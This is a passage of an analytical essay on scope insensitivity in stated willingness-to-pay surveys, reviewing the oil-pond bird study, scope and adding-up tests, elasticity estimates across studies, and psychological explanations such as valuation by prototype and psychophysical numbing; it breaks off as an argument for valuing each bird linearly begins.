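# Scope insensitivity: a bias to correct or an expression of symbolic value?

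## How strongly stated values respond to quantity

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to put nearly the same value on a good however much of it is on offer. A well-known example comes from a 1992 monograph by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Three groups offered on average $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds a year. One reading of these flat answers treats them as a mistake, which people could correct by making value proportional to the number of birds saved. On another reading, the money expresses what a person stands for, and the answers need no correction.

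The bird survey is one survey of one good, and economists and psychologists have argued since the mid-1980s about whether flat answers are normal for public goods (things that one person cannot buy for herself alone, such as clean lakes and surviving species). Money was at stake because contingent valuation, which asks people in a survey for their willingness to pay (WTP) for something without a market price, can put a figure on the damage from an oil spill. Exxon sponsored the bird survey and several of the other experiments that critics of the method cite most, and some of the main replies came from economists who design such surveys.

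### Two tests

In a scope test, a researcher offers one group a smaller amount of a good and a second group a larger amount, then checks whether the second group's average WTP is higher. Economists call this version external, or split-sample; in an internal test the same people value both amounts. In 1993 a panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, asked for scope tests in contingent valuation surveys. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, quote one of the faults for which the panel would call a survey's findings unreliable: "Inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". A scope test can show that WTP rises with the amount of the good, but not whether the rise is adequate.

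The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test. In the version that Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, give, WTP for A and B together should equal WTP for A plus WTP for B once the person already has A, after an allowance for income. The reasoning is short. Call W(A) the most a person would pay for A. If she pays exactly that and gets A, she is as well off as she was at the start, and a penny more would leave her worse off. Let W(B | A) be the most she would then pay for B. If she pays that too, she is still as well off as at the start, and now she has both goods. The money she has handed over is therefore the most she would pay for both at once:

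W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B | A)

B may be worth far less to her once she has A. The equation still holds, because the total falls by the same amount as the last term. Someone who cares about the first few lakes and hardly at all about the rest can reasonably state nearly the same value for many lakes as for a few in a scope test, but she should still pass the adding-up test.

The allowance for income is needed because a researcher gets the last term from a separate group, whose questionnaire describes A as already secure. Those people have A without having paid for it, so they are slightly richer than the woman in the derivation. The difference is negligible at the sums in these surveys. A household on $50,000 a year that pays $80 gives up 0.16 per cent of its income. If its WTP for B moves in proportion to income, the payment lowers an $80 offer by about 13 cents. For the same reason, a tight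 budget cannot explain why people offer so little extra for a hundred times as many birds.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argues that the adding-up test depends on assumptions too strong for the goods at issue. He cites work in which the condition fails once the researcher replaces a utility function without income effects with a slightly more general one. He also cites the objection that, to apply the test to the birds, Diamond had to treat saving birds from oil as equivalent to adding the same number of birds to the population, which many people would not do. The second point seems right about that application. The first matters little when the payments are a fraction of a per cent of income, unless the money people feel free to spend on such things is far smaller than their income. Randall and Hoehn (1996) argued that it is, because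 most household spending is fixed in the short run, so an $80 payment may come out of a small budget. A Norwegian survey, discussed below, gives some evidence on this.

### The early studies

Scope elasticity puts the studies on one scale. It is the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in quantity: 1 if WTP is proportional to quantity, 0 if it is flat. When WTP goes from W₁ to W₂ while quantity goes from Q₁ to Q₂,

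elasticity = ln(W₂/W₁) ÷ ln(Q₂/Q₁)

which for the bird survey comes to about 0.02.

The idea that stated values generally respond little to quantity began with a short telephone survey of Toronto residents, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented at a government workshop in 1984. Respondents would pay only a little more in taxes to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Later writers repeated the finding as settled fact. Carson read a gap of about 50 per cent off Kahneman's graph and observed that nobody had ever published a statistical test of it. He is right that 50 per cent is more than "slightly", but it is still small compared with the change in quantity. Even if Muskoka held a tenth of Ontario's lakes, a 50 per cent gap would mean an elasticity of 0.18, and a smaller share would make it lower.

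The evidence on wilderness areas in the American West is less consistent. Kahneman and colleagues report, from a 1993 survey by McFadden and Leonard, that residents of four western states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of their states' areas than to protect a single one. Counted in areas, that is an elasticity of about 0.06. McFadden (1994), in *Contingent Valuation and Social Choice*, analysed a series of wilderness experiments and concluded that they cast doubt on the reliability of contingent valuation for existence values, meaning what a place is worth to people merely by being there. But Carson reports a larger difference from experiments that Diamond and colleagues ran, with a mean of $28.54 for one area, the Selway-Bitterroot, and $78.90 for all 57. That difference is highly statistically significant. The elasticity also depends on whether quantity is counted in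 areas or acres. The Selway-Bitterroot is one of the largest areas and has roughly a tenth of the total acreage, so in acres the quantity rises only tenfold and the elasticity is 0.44. That is by far the most favourable figure from the early experiments.

Diamond and colleagues also compared WTP for three single areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They found no significant difference, but their test ignored which area was bigger. When Carson and a co-author reanalysed the answers with acreage as a number, WTP rose significantly with size, and they could not reject strict proportionality, at about $42 per million acres. This doesn't show that WTP is proportional to acreage in general, because over such a narrow range almost any rising curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line through zero. Extended to the roughly 13 million acres of all 57 areas, the same line predicts an offer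 of about $540, but people offered $78.90.

Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch ran an experiment in 1992 that mixes two effects which people still confuse. They gave three groups nested goods. The first group valued improved environmental services as a whole, then the share of that sum for disaster preparedness, then the share for rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started at disaster preparedness, and the third valued rescue equipment alone. The mean offers, as Carson reproduces them, were these:

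| Good | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

The scope test is the comparison down the diagonal, between the first thing that each group valued: $136, $152 and $123 for goods that get narrower and narrower. Along the bottom row the good stays the same and only its place in the sequence changes, and its value goes from $14 to $123. Carson maintains that the row is no embarrassment to economics, since people who have just paid for related goods should want the next one less. On the diagonal he objects that the first group had little reason to suppose that "environmental services" included disaster preparedness at all. That is a fair complaint about the wording, though it leaves rescue equipment alone worth nearly as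 much as the wider package that contained it. (The medians for those two were $25 and $50, which looks more like a response to scope.)

The most extreme result in the dispute also involves sequence. Kemp and Maxwell found in 1993 that people would pay $85 for protection against oil spills off Alaska when asked about it alone, but $0.29 when they divided up a sum for environmental protection in general. Kahneman and colleagues consider this an unequivocal breach of the adding-up rule. Carson leaves it out of his review of scope tests because the quantity of protection never changed, which is a fair reason. Strictly, the 29 cents is what oil-spill protection is worth to someone who already has everything else in the wider programme. It could be correct if everything else had satisfied 99.7 per cent of the wish for that protection, but that is very hard to believe. Kahneman and colleagues similarly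 doubt that cleaning up a few lakes would meet the public's demand for clean lakes. They add that in several studies, reminding people of the substitutes barely changed their answers.

### The evidence that people do respond

In 1994 Diamond and his fellow economist Jerry Hausman wrote that the critics' own experiments were the only quantitative tests they knew of. Carson searched the literature and listed more than 30 split-sample studies since 1984 with a statistically significant scope effect. They cover goods such as Canadian farmland, the survival chances of sea turtles, marine debris on distant beaches and waiting times in the British health service. Nineteen of the studies deal with goods that people value largely without using them, where critics had expected answers to vary least with quantity. Carson found only a few studies that failed to show a scope effect, and he blames small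 samples, poor questionnaires, hurried interviews by telephone or in shopping malls, and large programmes that respondents did not believe anyone would deliver. In one Kentucky survey, people valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving three quarters of them, probably because saving all of them sounded implausible.

Respondents in a study of Mono Lake in California attended to detail when they valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third far less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers. This was an internal test, so respondents saw the levels together, which makes the quantity much easier to take in.

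The bird survey has drawn particular criticism. Shoppers filled in the questionnaire by themselves, many were young, and the researchers could explain little of the variation in their answers. The questionnaire gave the numbers of birds but also described them as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who went by the percentages could reasonably have read all three as "very few". A few huge offers also distorted the averages. After trimming the extremes, Carson finds a significant relation, with offers of about $47 plus $8.50 for each percentage point of the population saved. Taken at face value, though, his estimate implies that offers rise by roughly a third when the number of birds goes up a hundredfold, an elasticity of about 0.07. He concedes that the survey, for what it is worth, is probably evidence of insensitivity.

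Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who talked through their answers with an interviewer present, and reported no significant effect of scope. Carson reanalysed their data with a test that uses the order of the three quantities and found a significant effect. The median offers were $25, $30 and $50, so a survey that Carson counts as a pass has an elasticity of about 0.15. Here, as in most of this literature, a significant effect is far from a proportional one. A scope test rules out a difference of zero, and with a large enough sample a difference of two dollars will pass.

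A second weakness in Carson's list is that many of the studies changed the kind of good as well as the amount. One of the two large surveys he singles out for clean designs and strong results covered wildlife harmed by chemicals on the seabed off Los Angeles. People offered more to help four species (the bald eagle, peregrine falcon, white croaker and kelp bass) than to help the two fish species alone. As Kahneman and colleagues object, this result fits equally well with people caring more about eagles than about croakers. Such a study cannot settle what happens when only the number changes.

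Failed scope tests can mislead as well. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about four local issues. Water quality passed the test, with average offers of $107 for one chain of lakes and $260 for every lake in two counties. Wolves failed, at $42 for a population of 300 and $40 for 800. Offers for biodiversity fell from $173 for the two counties to $125 for the whole north of the state. Follow-up interviews explained some of these results. One man would give $500 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800, because he expected the larger population to turn the public against wolves. Another owner had property on the chain of lakes and felt more responsible for it than for the rest. Both had considered the quantity. But averages can also hide a good deal of insensitivity.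 Even for water quality, the issue with the clearest pass, only 41 per cent of individuals offered more for all the lakes than for the chain.

Since Carson wrote, Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) have reviewed 111 studies of environmental goods that people value without using, in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*. The share of studies that failed a scope test rose from 49 per cent between 1987 and 2001 to 59 per cent between 2001 and 2016. If bad technique were the only cause, one would expect failures to become rarer as technique improved. The figures are not directly comparable with Carson's, since he set out to collect significant results, and a study with several tests can fail one and pass another. Still, they make it hard to keep treating insensitivity as a few isolated accidents.

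### How large the response is

Whether the Norwegian survey shows sensitivity to scope depends on how the answers are analysed. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) uses 1,400 people's answers to a 2013 web survey about the Lofoten Islands, a famous stretch of Arctic coast. Each person read about an oil spill of one of four sizes, soiling from 5 to 400 kilometres of shore, and voted for or against a yearly tax of a stated amount to prevent it. Mean WTP per household, estimated from the votes, was 1,086, 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 Norwegian kroner, from the smallest spill to the largest. The difference in WTP between the smallest and largest spills is significant (p = 0.002), but the differences across all four sizes together are not (p = 0.14).

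The questionnaire described the spill as certain to happen within ten years unless the country took new measures, but respondents on average put the chance of the small spill at 54 per cent and of the very large one at only 27 per cent. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted the willingness-to-pay estimates to equal probabilities, the range widened to between 1,020 and 2,394 kroner, and the differences across all four sizes were statistically significant at the lenient 10 per cent level. This is the best direct evidence that doubts about the scenario can hide some of people's response to scope. It also supports one of Carson's criticisms of the older surveys.

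Other choices in the analysis weakened the effect of spill size. A method that assumes no particular statistical distribution of WTP gave 1,141 kroner for the smallest spill and 1,327 for the largest, with a dip in between. The main analysis excludes a quarter of the respondents because of the reasons they gave for their votes, and including them weakens the effect. The researchers also considered Randall and Hoehn's small-pot explanation. They allowed for household income, reasoning that better-off people should be freer to respond to scope, but found no improvement.

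Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27 between the smallest and the largest spill, and 0.41 after the adjustment for probabilities. These figures need care. The authors use a midpoint formula, which expresses each change as a share of the average of the two values. By that formula no increase in quantity, however vast, can exceed 200 per cent. The logarithmic formula gives 0.12 and 0.19 for the same kroner. The table applies it to the published figures throughout:

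| Comparison | Quantity multiplies by | WTP multiplies by | Elasticity | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, original survey (means) | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 | Kahneman and colleagues |
| Birds, repeat with interviewer (medians) | 100 | 2.00 | 0.15 | Carson |
| Wilderness, by number of areas | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 | Kahneman and colleagues |
| Wilderness, by acreage | about 10 | 2.76 | 0.44 | Carson |
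| Wisconsin lakes, by number of lakes | about 575 | 2.43 | 0.14 | Heberlein and colleagues |
| Lofoten oil spill, by length of coast | 80 | 1.72 | 0.12 | Lopes and Kipperberg |
| Lofoten, at equal probabilities | 80 | 2.35 | 0.19 | Lopes and Kipperberg |

Apart from the birds in the first row and the first wilderness comparison, defenders of the method can fairly cite these cases as evidence of sensitivity, yet only one has an elasticity near 0.5. The wider literature looks similar. Of the 21 studies for which Burrows and colleagues could calculate an elasticity, twelve are below 0.2, including nine below 0.10, and only three are above 0.5.

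Many studies that pass a scope test yield no elasticity. In *Sensitivity to Scope*, Mullarkey and Bishop (1999) asked Wisconsin residents about rerouting a highway around 110 acres of wetland. One group learned that the state would create replacement wetlands, and the other did not, so the second group stood to lose more. On the strictest reading of the answers, the second group offered a mean of $20.77 against the first group's $13.68, and the difference held up under most of the checks. But nobody can say how many times greater the loss was, or therefore whether a mean about 50% higher is a large or small response. The survey of damage from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, published by Bishop and colleagues in 2017, also passed. Lopes and Kipperberg count three earlier oil-spill surveys with an external scope test, and this was the only one to pass. It is strong evidence against complete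 indifference to scope, but a pass alone does not support the claim that value is proportional to quantity.

### What would count as adequate

The NOAA panel itself complained, in a 1994 addendum quoted by Lopes and Kipperberg, that any purely statistical definition of sensitivity depends "(foolishly)" on sample size. It said that it had in mind surveys whose estimates are "implausibly unresponsive". This standard is more sensible than a significance test, but it leaves open how unresponsive an estimate must be to count as implausible.

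Some economists accept any elasticity significantly above zero. Burrows and colleagues use thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, and Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 enough. If people offer $80 for 2,000 birds, they should offer about $200 for 200,000 birds at an elasticity of 0.2, $800 at 0.5, and $8,000 at 1. The midpoint formula is even more lenient. For very large increases in quantity, an offer 50% higher is enough to reach 0.2, whether the number of birds grows a hundredfold or a millionfold. Kahneman's Ontario lakes result would just about reach 0.2 on Carson's own reading of the graph.

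Economic theory does not determine how strongly stated values should respond to quantity. Amiran and Hagen showed in 2010 that well-behaved preferences are compatible with any elasticity between 0 and 1. If the value of each further unit falls steeply, a stated value that barely rises with quantity accurately reflects what someone wants. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that Norwegians may see Lofoten as a place that any serious spill would ruin. The elasticity alone cannot distinguish someone with this view from someone who paid no attention to the size of the spill.

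The adding-up test can in principle separate the two, but it needs extra groups of respondents, which researchers have rarely paid for. Desvousges, who had led the original bird survey, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for studies that let them judge the size of the response as well as its significance, and found three. Chapman and colleagues responded by criticizing their criteria. By then some of the critics had given up on the method altogether. According to an OECD review of the debate, Hausman called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012, with insensitivity to scope as one of his three main reasons.

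## How the mind gives one answer for different quantities

A shopper who would offer about $80 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000 may have considered the number and decided that it hardly mattered, or may never have used it at all. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could lead people to leave the number out of their answer or give it less weight, and the predictions differ. Some imply that offers will stay level as the number grows, others that offers will rise slowly, and in some circumstances offers may even fall.

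### One bird for all the birds

Kahneman and colleagues consider someone who reads that birds are drowning in ponds of waste oil. The story probably brings to mind a single scene, in which an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers cannot get out. When the researcher asks for a sum of money, the reader names one that matches the strength of her feeling about this bird. The scene contains one bird however many die, so the number of deaths has little effect unless something draws her attention to it. Kahneman and colleagues call this valuation by prototype, where the prototype is a typical member that stands in for the whole set.

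The idea is more convincing because people neglect the size of a set in other judgments too, not only those about birds. In experiments on discomfort, participants hold a hand in cold water or undergo a painful medical procedure, report from moment to moment how bad it feels, and afterwards judge the episode as a whole. Their overall judgment reflects a typical moment, and the length of the episode hardly affects it. Because the ending strongly influences which moment people remember, adding a stretch of diminishing pain makes the whole episode seem less bad, although it adds to the total pain. In other experiments, people read a personality sketch and estimate the chance that the person is, for example, a lawyer. They go by how well the sketch fits the stereotype of a lawyer and give too little weight to how common lawyers are.

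Nobody thinks that a patient who ignores the length of a painful procedure is expressing a value, so these parallels favour a general weakness in dealing with size, but they don't prove that the same weakness produced the bird result. Kahneman and colleagues cite no evidence of what the shoppers pictured.

In unpublished research, Kahneman and the psychologist Ilana Ritov studied what people do once they notice the size of a problem. They told people that the population of a species in a coastal preserve had fallen by a stated percentage, and varied the percentage and the emotional appeal of the species. Some people rated the importance of the problem, and others decided how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to that species. A larger decline raised both the ratings and the amounts diverted, but by almost the same amount for popular and unpopular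 species.

That result is strange if people are valuing animals. Suppose someone cares four times as much about a dolphin as about a certain fish, and the two populations are equally large. When the decline worsens from 25 to 50 per cent, her contribution should rise four times as much for the dolphins as for the fish. If it rises by $3 for both, she is adding the size of the decline to her feeling about the species, as one more bad feature of the situation, instead of multiplying the two.

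The additive pattern may be an artifact of the rating scale. If ratings are roughly logarithmic, someone who multiplied correctly could still give ratings that look like addition, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This explanation is less plausible for the contributions in dollars, though the $40 limit may have compressed the differences at the top. The pattern also appears in the experiments on painful episodes, where people seem to reason that a procedure was quite painful but at least it was short.

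Valuation by prototype applies only to sets whose members are much alike. A list of eagles, falcons and two obscure species of fish has no typical member. For such mixed lists, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people go by the item they value most, so the other items would again add little.

### Dollars as a scale of feeling

If a feeling sets the offer, other ways of expressing that feeling should put public issues in much the same order. Kahneman and Ritov tested this in 1994 on 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. The visitors read headlines about 37 problems, each with a one-sentence remedy, such as a programme to protect the peregrine falcon from pollution. Each visitor answered in only one way, by stating a WTP or by rating political support, importance or the satisfaction expected from contributing. The researchers then ranked the problems by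 the average answer on each measure and correlated the rankings (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation):

| | WTP | Support | Importance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTP | 0.87 | | | |
| Support | 0.84 | 0.85 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The figures on the diagonal give the reliability of each measure. The ranking by dollars correlates at 0.84 with the ranking by expected satisfaction, which is nearly as high as one could hope for when the dollar ranking has a reliability of only 0.87. Results were similar in a study that involved no purchases, in which 899 adults eligible for jury service judged 28 cases of harm from faulty products. The ranking by punitive damages in dollars correlated at 0.92 with the ranking by how severely people wanted to punish the firm, and at 0.80 with the ranking by outrage.

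Kahneman and colleagues conclude from results like these that stated WTP is an attitude expression, a report of how strongly someone feels for or against a thing, in whatever units the researcher supplies. The correlations alone cannot establish this, because an economist would also expect people to pay more for what they consider more important, and because averages over large groups agree better than individuals' answers do. In a related study with full-length surveys, the median correlation between an individual's dollar amounts and ratings was 0.51.

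Anchoring gives a stronger reason to distrust the dollar figures. An anchor is a number that people consider before they give their own. Another group of Exploratorium visitors considered saving 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. They first said whether they would pay a particular sum, then named the most they would pay. Those who had considered $5 offered $20.30 on average, and those who had considered $400 offered $143.12. So a sum the researchers picked changed the offers sevenfold, whereas in the original bird survey a hundredfold change in the number of birds changed them by a tenth. Anchors also moved people's average guess about the height of the tallest redwood from 282 feet to 844, so the $400 question need not have worked by hinting at what saving seabirds costs. People seem to have a feeling about seabirds but no settled rate for converting it into money.

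### Feeling and calculation

If feeling makes people less sensitive to quantity, people who feel less and calculate more should respond more to it. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) tested this in *Music, pandas, and muggers*. In one experiment, they asked undergraduates the most they would donate to rescue either one panda or four. Some students saw each panda as a photograph, and others saw it as a dot. A blog post about the experiment, *Collapse to soles when asking for money* (2012), gives some of the averages. Students who saw photographs offered $19.49 for one panda and $18.95 for four, while those who saw a single dot offered $11.67. Replacing the dot with a photograph therefore raised the average offer by two thirds, but adding three more photographed pandas did not raise it (an elasticity of about −0.02).

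In another experiment, participants said how much they would pay for either five or ten Madonna CDs. Beforehand, some had described their feelings about emotionally charged topics, while others had solved numerical problems. The number of CDs affected their offers less after the emotional questions. This result complements the panda experiment because buying CDs for oneself does little to express support for a cause.

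Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that when people rely mainly on feeling, the value they assign jumps as the quantity goes from nothing to something and then stays almost level, whereas when they rely mainly on calculation, it comes closer to a straight line. A mixture of the two would give the curve that economists usually assume, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly. On this view, the flat answers about birds depend partly on how the questionnaire describes the birds. A more vivid description should raise the offers and make them depend less on the number of birds.

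A later set of experiments challenges the claim that feeling takes no notice of quantity beyond the first step. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020), in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, use "system 1" in the usual sense of quick, effortless and often emotional thinking, as opposed to the slower calculation of "system 2". They argue that quick thinking does register quantity, but as rank. It detects that one amount is larger than another and largely misses how much larger. Their formula for the value of an option, on a scale where the smallest option is 0 and the largest is 1, is

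value = (1 − w) × (share of the other options that are smaller) + w × (distance from the smallest option ÷ full range)

The weight w is 1 for someone who attends only to distances and 0 for someone who attends only to rank.

In their first experiment, people said what they would pay for each of three pizzas. When the sizes were 10, 12 and 18 inches, the middle pizza was a quarter of the way from the smallest to the largest by diameter and halfway by rank. People's offers put it 37 per cent of the way, which makes w about one half. When the middle pizza was 16 inches, three quarters of the way by diameter, the offers put it at 59 per cent. In both cases rank moved the offers for the middle pizza towards the halfway point. Adding labels such as "small", "medium" and "large" strengthened this effect. In other experiments, time pressure had a similar effect, and rank had more influence on people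 who did badly on a short test of whether they tend to check their first thought.

In one experiment, Schley and colleagues offered 1,002 people in Britain a choice between £10 for themselves and £10 for a charity, and carried out the decisions of 50 of them. The charity always ranked second of three by the share of its funds spent on programmes. When that share was 78 per cent, 24.6 per cent of people donated, and when it was 91 per cent, 44.2 per cent did. When the researchers graded the three charities A, B and C, the gap narrowed sharply, with 33.9 and 38.0 per cent donating. Most people seem to have used the letter B as a quick answer and considered nothing further.

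The experiments tell us less about the bird question than the paper's title suggests. Participants always saw at least three amounts together, whereas each shopper in the bird survey saw only one and had nothing on the page to rank it against. People also saw the pandas and the CDs one quantity at a time, so the two sets of results are compatible, as Schley and colleagues recognize. Sensitivity to rank also doesn't make people's valuations close to proportional. Someone who valued 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds purely by rank would place the middle number halfway between the others, although by count it is only 9 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest.

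### Numbness to large numbers

Another explanation treats numbers of lives like the brightness of lamps. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it exceeds a certain percentage of what was there before. Later experiments on the senses fitted a power function:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^β

The exponent β is an elasticity. With β at 0.5, a lamp four times as intense looks twice as bright. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites a study that estimated the exponent for the death tolls of wars at 0.32. At that value, a war that kills nine times as many people seems about twice as great. (The paper gives "three times", which would require an exponent of about 0.5.) When the study gave the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent was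 0.99, so the exponent depends heavily on how the tolls are described.

They call the effect psychophysical numbing. If the perceived size of a disaster levels off as the toll grows, saving a fixed number of people will seem to achieve less in a large disaster than in a small one. If perceived size is proportional to the toll raised to the power of 0.32, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces it about 18 times as much as cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000, although both save 1,000 people.

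Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues looked for this effect among American students in 1994, when refugees from Rwanda were dying of cholera in Zaire. In one study, 54 students compared aid programmes in pairs and rated their preference on a scale from −6 to 6. A programme that would save 4,500 refugees, compared with a jobs or transport programme, scored 0.45 when the camp held 11,000 refugees and −0.20 when it held 250,000. When asked directly, 44 per cent of the students thought it better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14 per cent preferred the larger camp and 42 per cent had no preference.

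Few students gave what could be a good reason to favour the small camp, that people in a large one might fight over scarce water or catch cholera again. Only one mentioned fighting, and several of the seven who mentioned contagion used it as an argument for the large camp. A second study, with 162 students, varied how much help each camp already had. If students were worried about riots or reinfection, they should have been most reluctant to help large camps with little water, yet they preferred small camps just as strongly where most of the need had already been met. Overall, students chose to send a water-purification plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large ones 59 per cent.

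In a third study, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment must save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. Sixty-five per cent required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Among the 28 per cent whose requirement stayed the same, the median was 100 lives. The students who ignored the death toll therefore set by far the highest value on each life.

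All three studies vary the number of people at risk, while the bird survey varies the number saved. The same curve can still be applied to the birds if covering the ponds prevents all the deaths. At an exponent of 0.32, a hundredfold rise in the number of birds should multiply offers by about 4.4, from $80 to roughly $350, but shoppers offered $88. Numbing of this strength implies a stronger response than the Wisconsin lakes or the Lofoten coast produced, and it cannot by itself explain the original bird result. That result looks more like the step predicted by valuation by feeling or by prototype.

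Writers on numbing also disagree about where the curve comes from. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues consider it ingrained in perception. An article from the British Academy traces it instead to the disasters people hear about. Most fatal events kill few people, so someone who judges a death toll by comparing it with others will be very sensitive to differences among small tolls and insensitive to differences among large ones. If this is right, sensitivity should vary between countries according to the tolls people there are used to, which we would not expect if the curve were a fixed feature of perception.

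The psychologist Paul Slovic has since argued that the problem goes beyond a flattening curve. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) writes that people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one in danger, but that the same life loses its value when it is one of many. The title of Slovic's *If I Look At The Mass* comes from Mother Teresa, who said that she would never act if she looked at the mass but would if she looked at the one. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* applies the idea to wildlife and reports that in some cases compassion declines as the number of victims grows. The 54-cent drop between one photographed panda and four is too small to count as an example. A true decline would be hard to reconcile with valuation by prototype, which implies the same response to one victim as to a thousand similar ones.

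### Risks to the person who pays

All these mechanisms should affect what people pay for their own safety as well as what they pay for birds. Safety is therefore a useful test of the symbolic reading, which holds that a payment has value as an expression of what a person stands for, largely regardless of what it achieves. People have little reason to express a commitment when they pay to reduce their own chance of dying. If their answers vary properly with quantity for personal risk but not for birds, the symbolic reading gains support.

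Economic theory also gives a much firmer standard here. For wildlife, the value of each further unit may fall as steeply as a person likes. For small risks of death it should hardly fall at all. Let u be the value to someone of living with her present wealth, d the value of being dead, and m the value to her of one more dollar while alive. She pays W to reduce her risk of death by a small amount r. The payment gains her r × (u − d), an extra chance of living instead of dying, and it costs her about W × m, since she will almost certainly live to miss the money. At the most she would pay, gain and cost are equal:

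W ≈ r × (u − d) ÷ m

The last part doesn't depend on r, so doubling the reduction in risk should double the payment. The elasticity should be close to 1, as long as the payment is small relative to her wealth.

The answers fall far short of that. Kahneman and colleagues describe an unpublished survey by Carson and Robert Mitchell on the risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, WTP rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, an elasticity of 0.22. If each sum buys one year without the risk, the smaller offer comes to $945,000 per death avoided and the larger to about $6,300. Many households could not have paid the roughly $2,300 that a proportional answer to the larger risk would have required, but a limited budget hardly explains why people offered only about $15.

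In a 1995 study, British respondents offered 29 per cent more for a programme to reduce non-fatal road injuries when it prevented three times as many, an elasticity of 0.23. Such insensitivity is easy to miss. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed the surveys on health risks in 1999 and found most of them poorly designed to show whether answers respond to the size of the risk. They also repeated a recent survey that had reported plausible values, and found serious insensitivity there too. The US Environmental Protection Agency describes inadequate sensitivity to magnitude as one of the most significant violations of economic theory in such surveys.

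These results count against explaining flat answers by symbolism alone. People respond weakly to quantity even when they themselves would benefit. They would pay $4 to avoid one risk and only $15 to avoid a risk 600 times as large, and it is hard to see what they could be expressing by that. For personal risk, the case for calling the pattern a mistake is about as strong as it could be.

The answers about birds may involve more than the same mistake. An elasticity of 0.2 is low, but the original bird survey gave 0.02, so something else may make people even less responsive when they give to a cause. Few people have any sense of what 0.004 deaths per 1,000 amounts to, so the low figures for personal risk may also partly reflect a difficulty with small probabilities that the shoppers asked about birds didn't face. Neither the water survey nor the road survey isolates self-interest completely,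 since cleaner water and safer roads protect other people too.

Valuation by prototype explains why a shopper gives the same answer for different numbers of birds, but it explains less about why she offers $80 for birds she will never see. The feeling behind the $80 could well include a commitment to wildlife, or the satisfaction of giving that economists call warm glow, and she could still have overlooked the number of birds for the same reason that people overlook the length of a painful procedure.

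### Attitudes in place of preferences

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the shopper has an attitude, a liking or concern of a certain strength, toward the birds as she pictures them at that moment. In their view she has no preference over quantities, so her $80 cannot report one. This conclusion fits neither reading of her flat answer. The bias reading assumes that she does have a preference about numbers of birds, which her answer distorts, while the symbolic reading assumes that her payment expresses a commitment that justifies ignoring the number. They attribute the fault of contingent valuation to "an incorrect theory" and compare the search for the economic value of the whooping crane to measuring the properties of the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light.

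They base this on answers to hypothetical questions, and they accept that one could use their model for surveys while keeping the standard theory for decisions with real consequences. Much of their evidence also doesn't establish that no preference exists. One would expect unstable answers from people without preferences, but also from people whose preferences are vague or who have never had to express them in dollars.

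Kahneman and colleagues call the number of birds "surely a relevant consideration", and their proposal for public policy takes it into account. Officials would draw up a small set of hypothetical cases of environmental damage, from slight to severe, and seek professional and political agreement on a dollar value for each. Members of the public would later compare a real case with these benchmarks instead of naming a dollar amount themselves. Experts would help set the scale because Kahneman and colleagues expect them to consider the extent and duration of the damage, which lay people tend to neglect. The number of birds would then affect the final figure largely because experts had decided that it should.

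## Making value proportional to number

Kahneman and colleagues would let experts decide how much the number of birds should count. The linear repair replaces the experts' judgment with the rule that saving a hundred times as many birds is worth a hundred times as much. Defenders of the rule appeal either to what each death means for the bird that dies or to how small a share of the whole population is at stake.

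### The argument from each bird

The argument about individual birds goes roughly like this:

1. Drowning in an oil pond is bad for the bird that drowns.
2. How bad it is for that bird does not depend on how many other birds drown.
3. The badness of all the deaths together is the sum of their badness for each bird.
4. So, if the birds are much alike, a hundred times as many deaths are a hundred times as bad.

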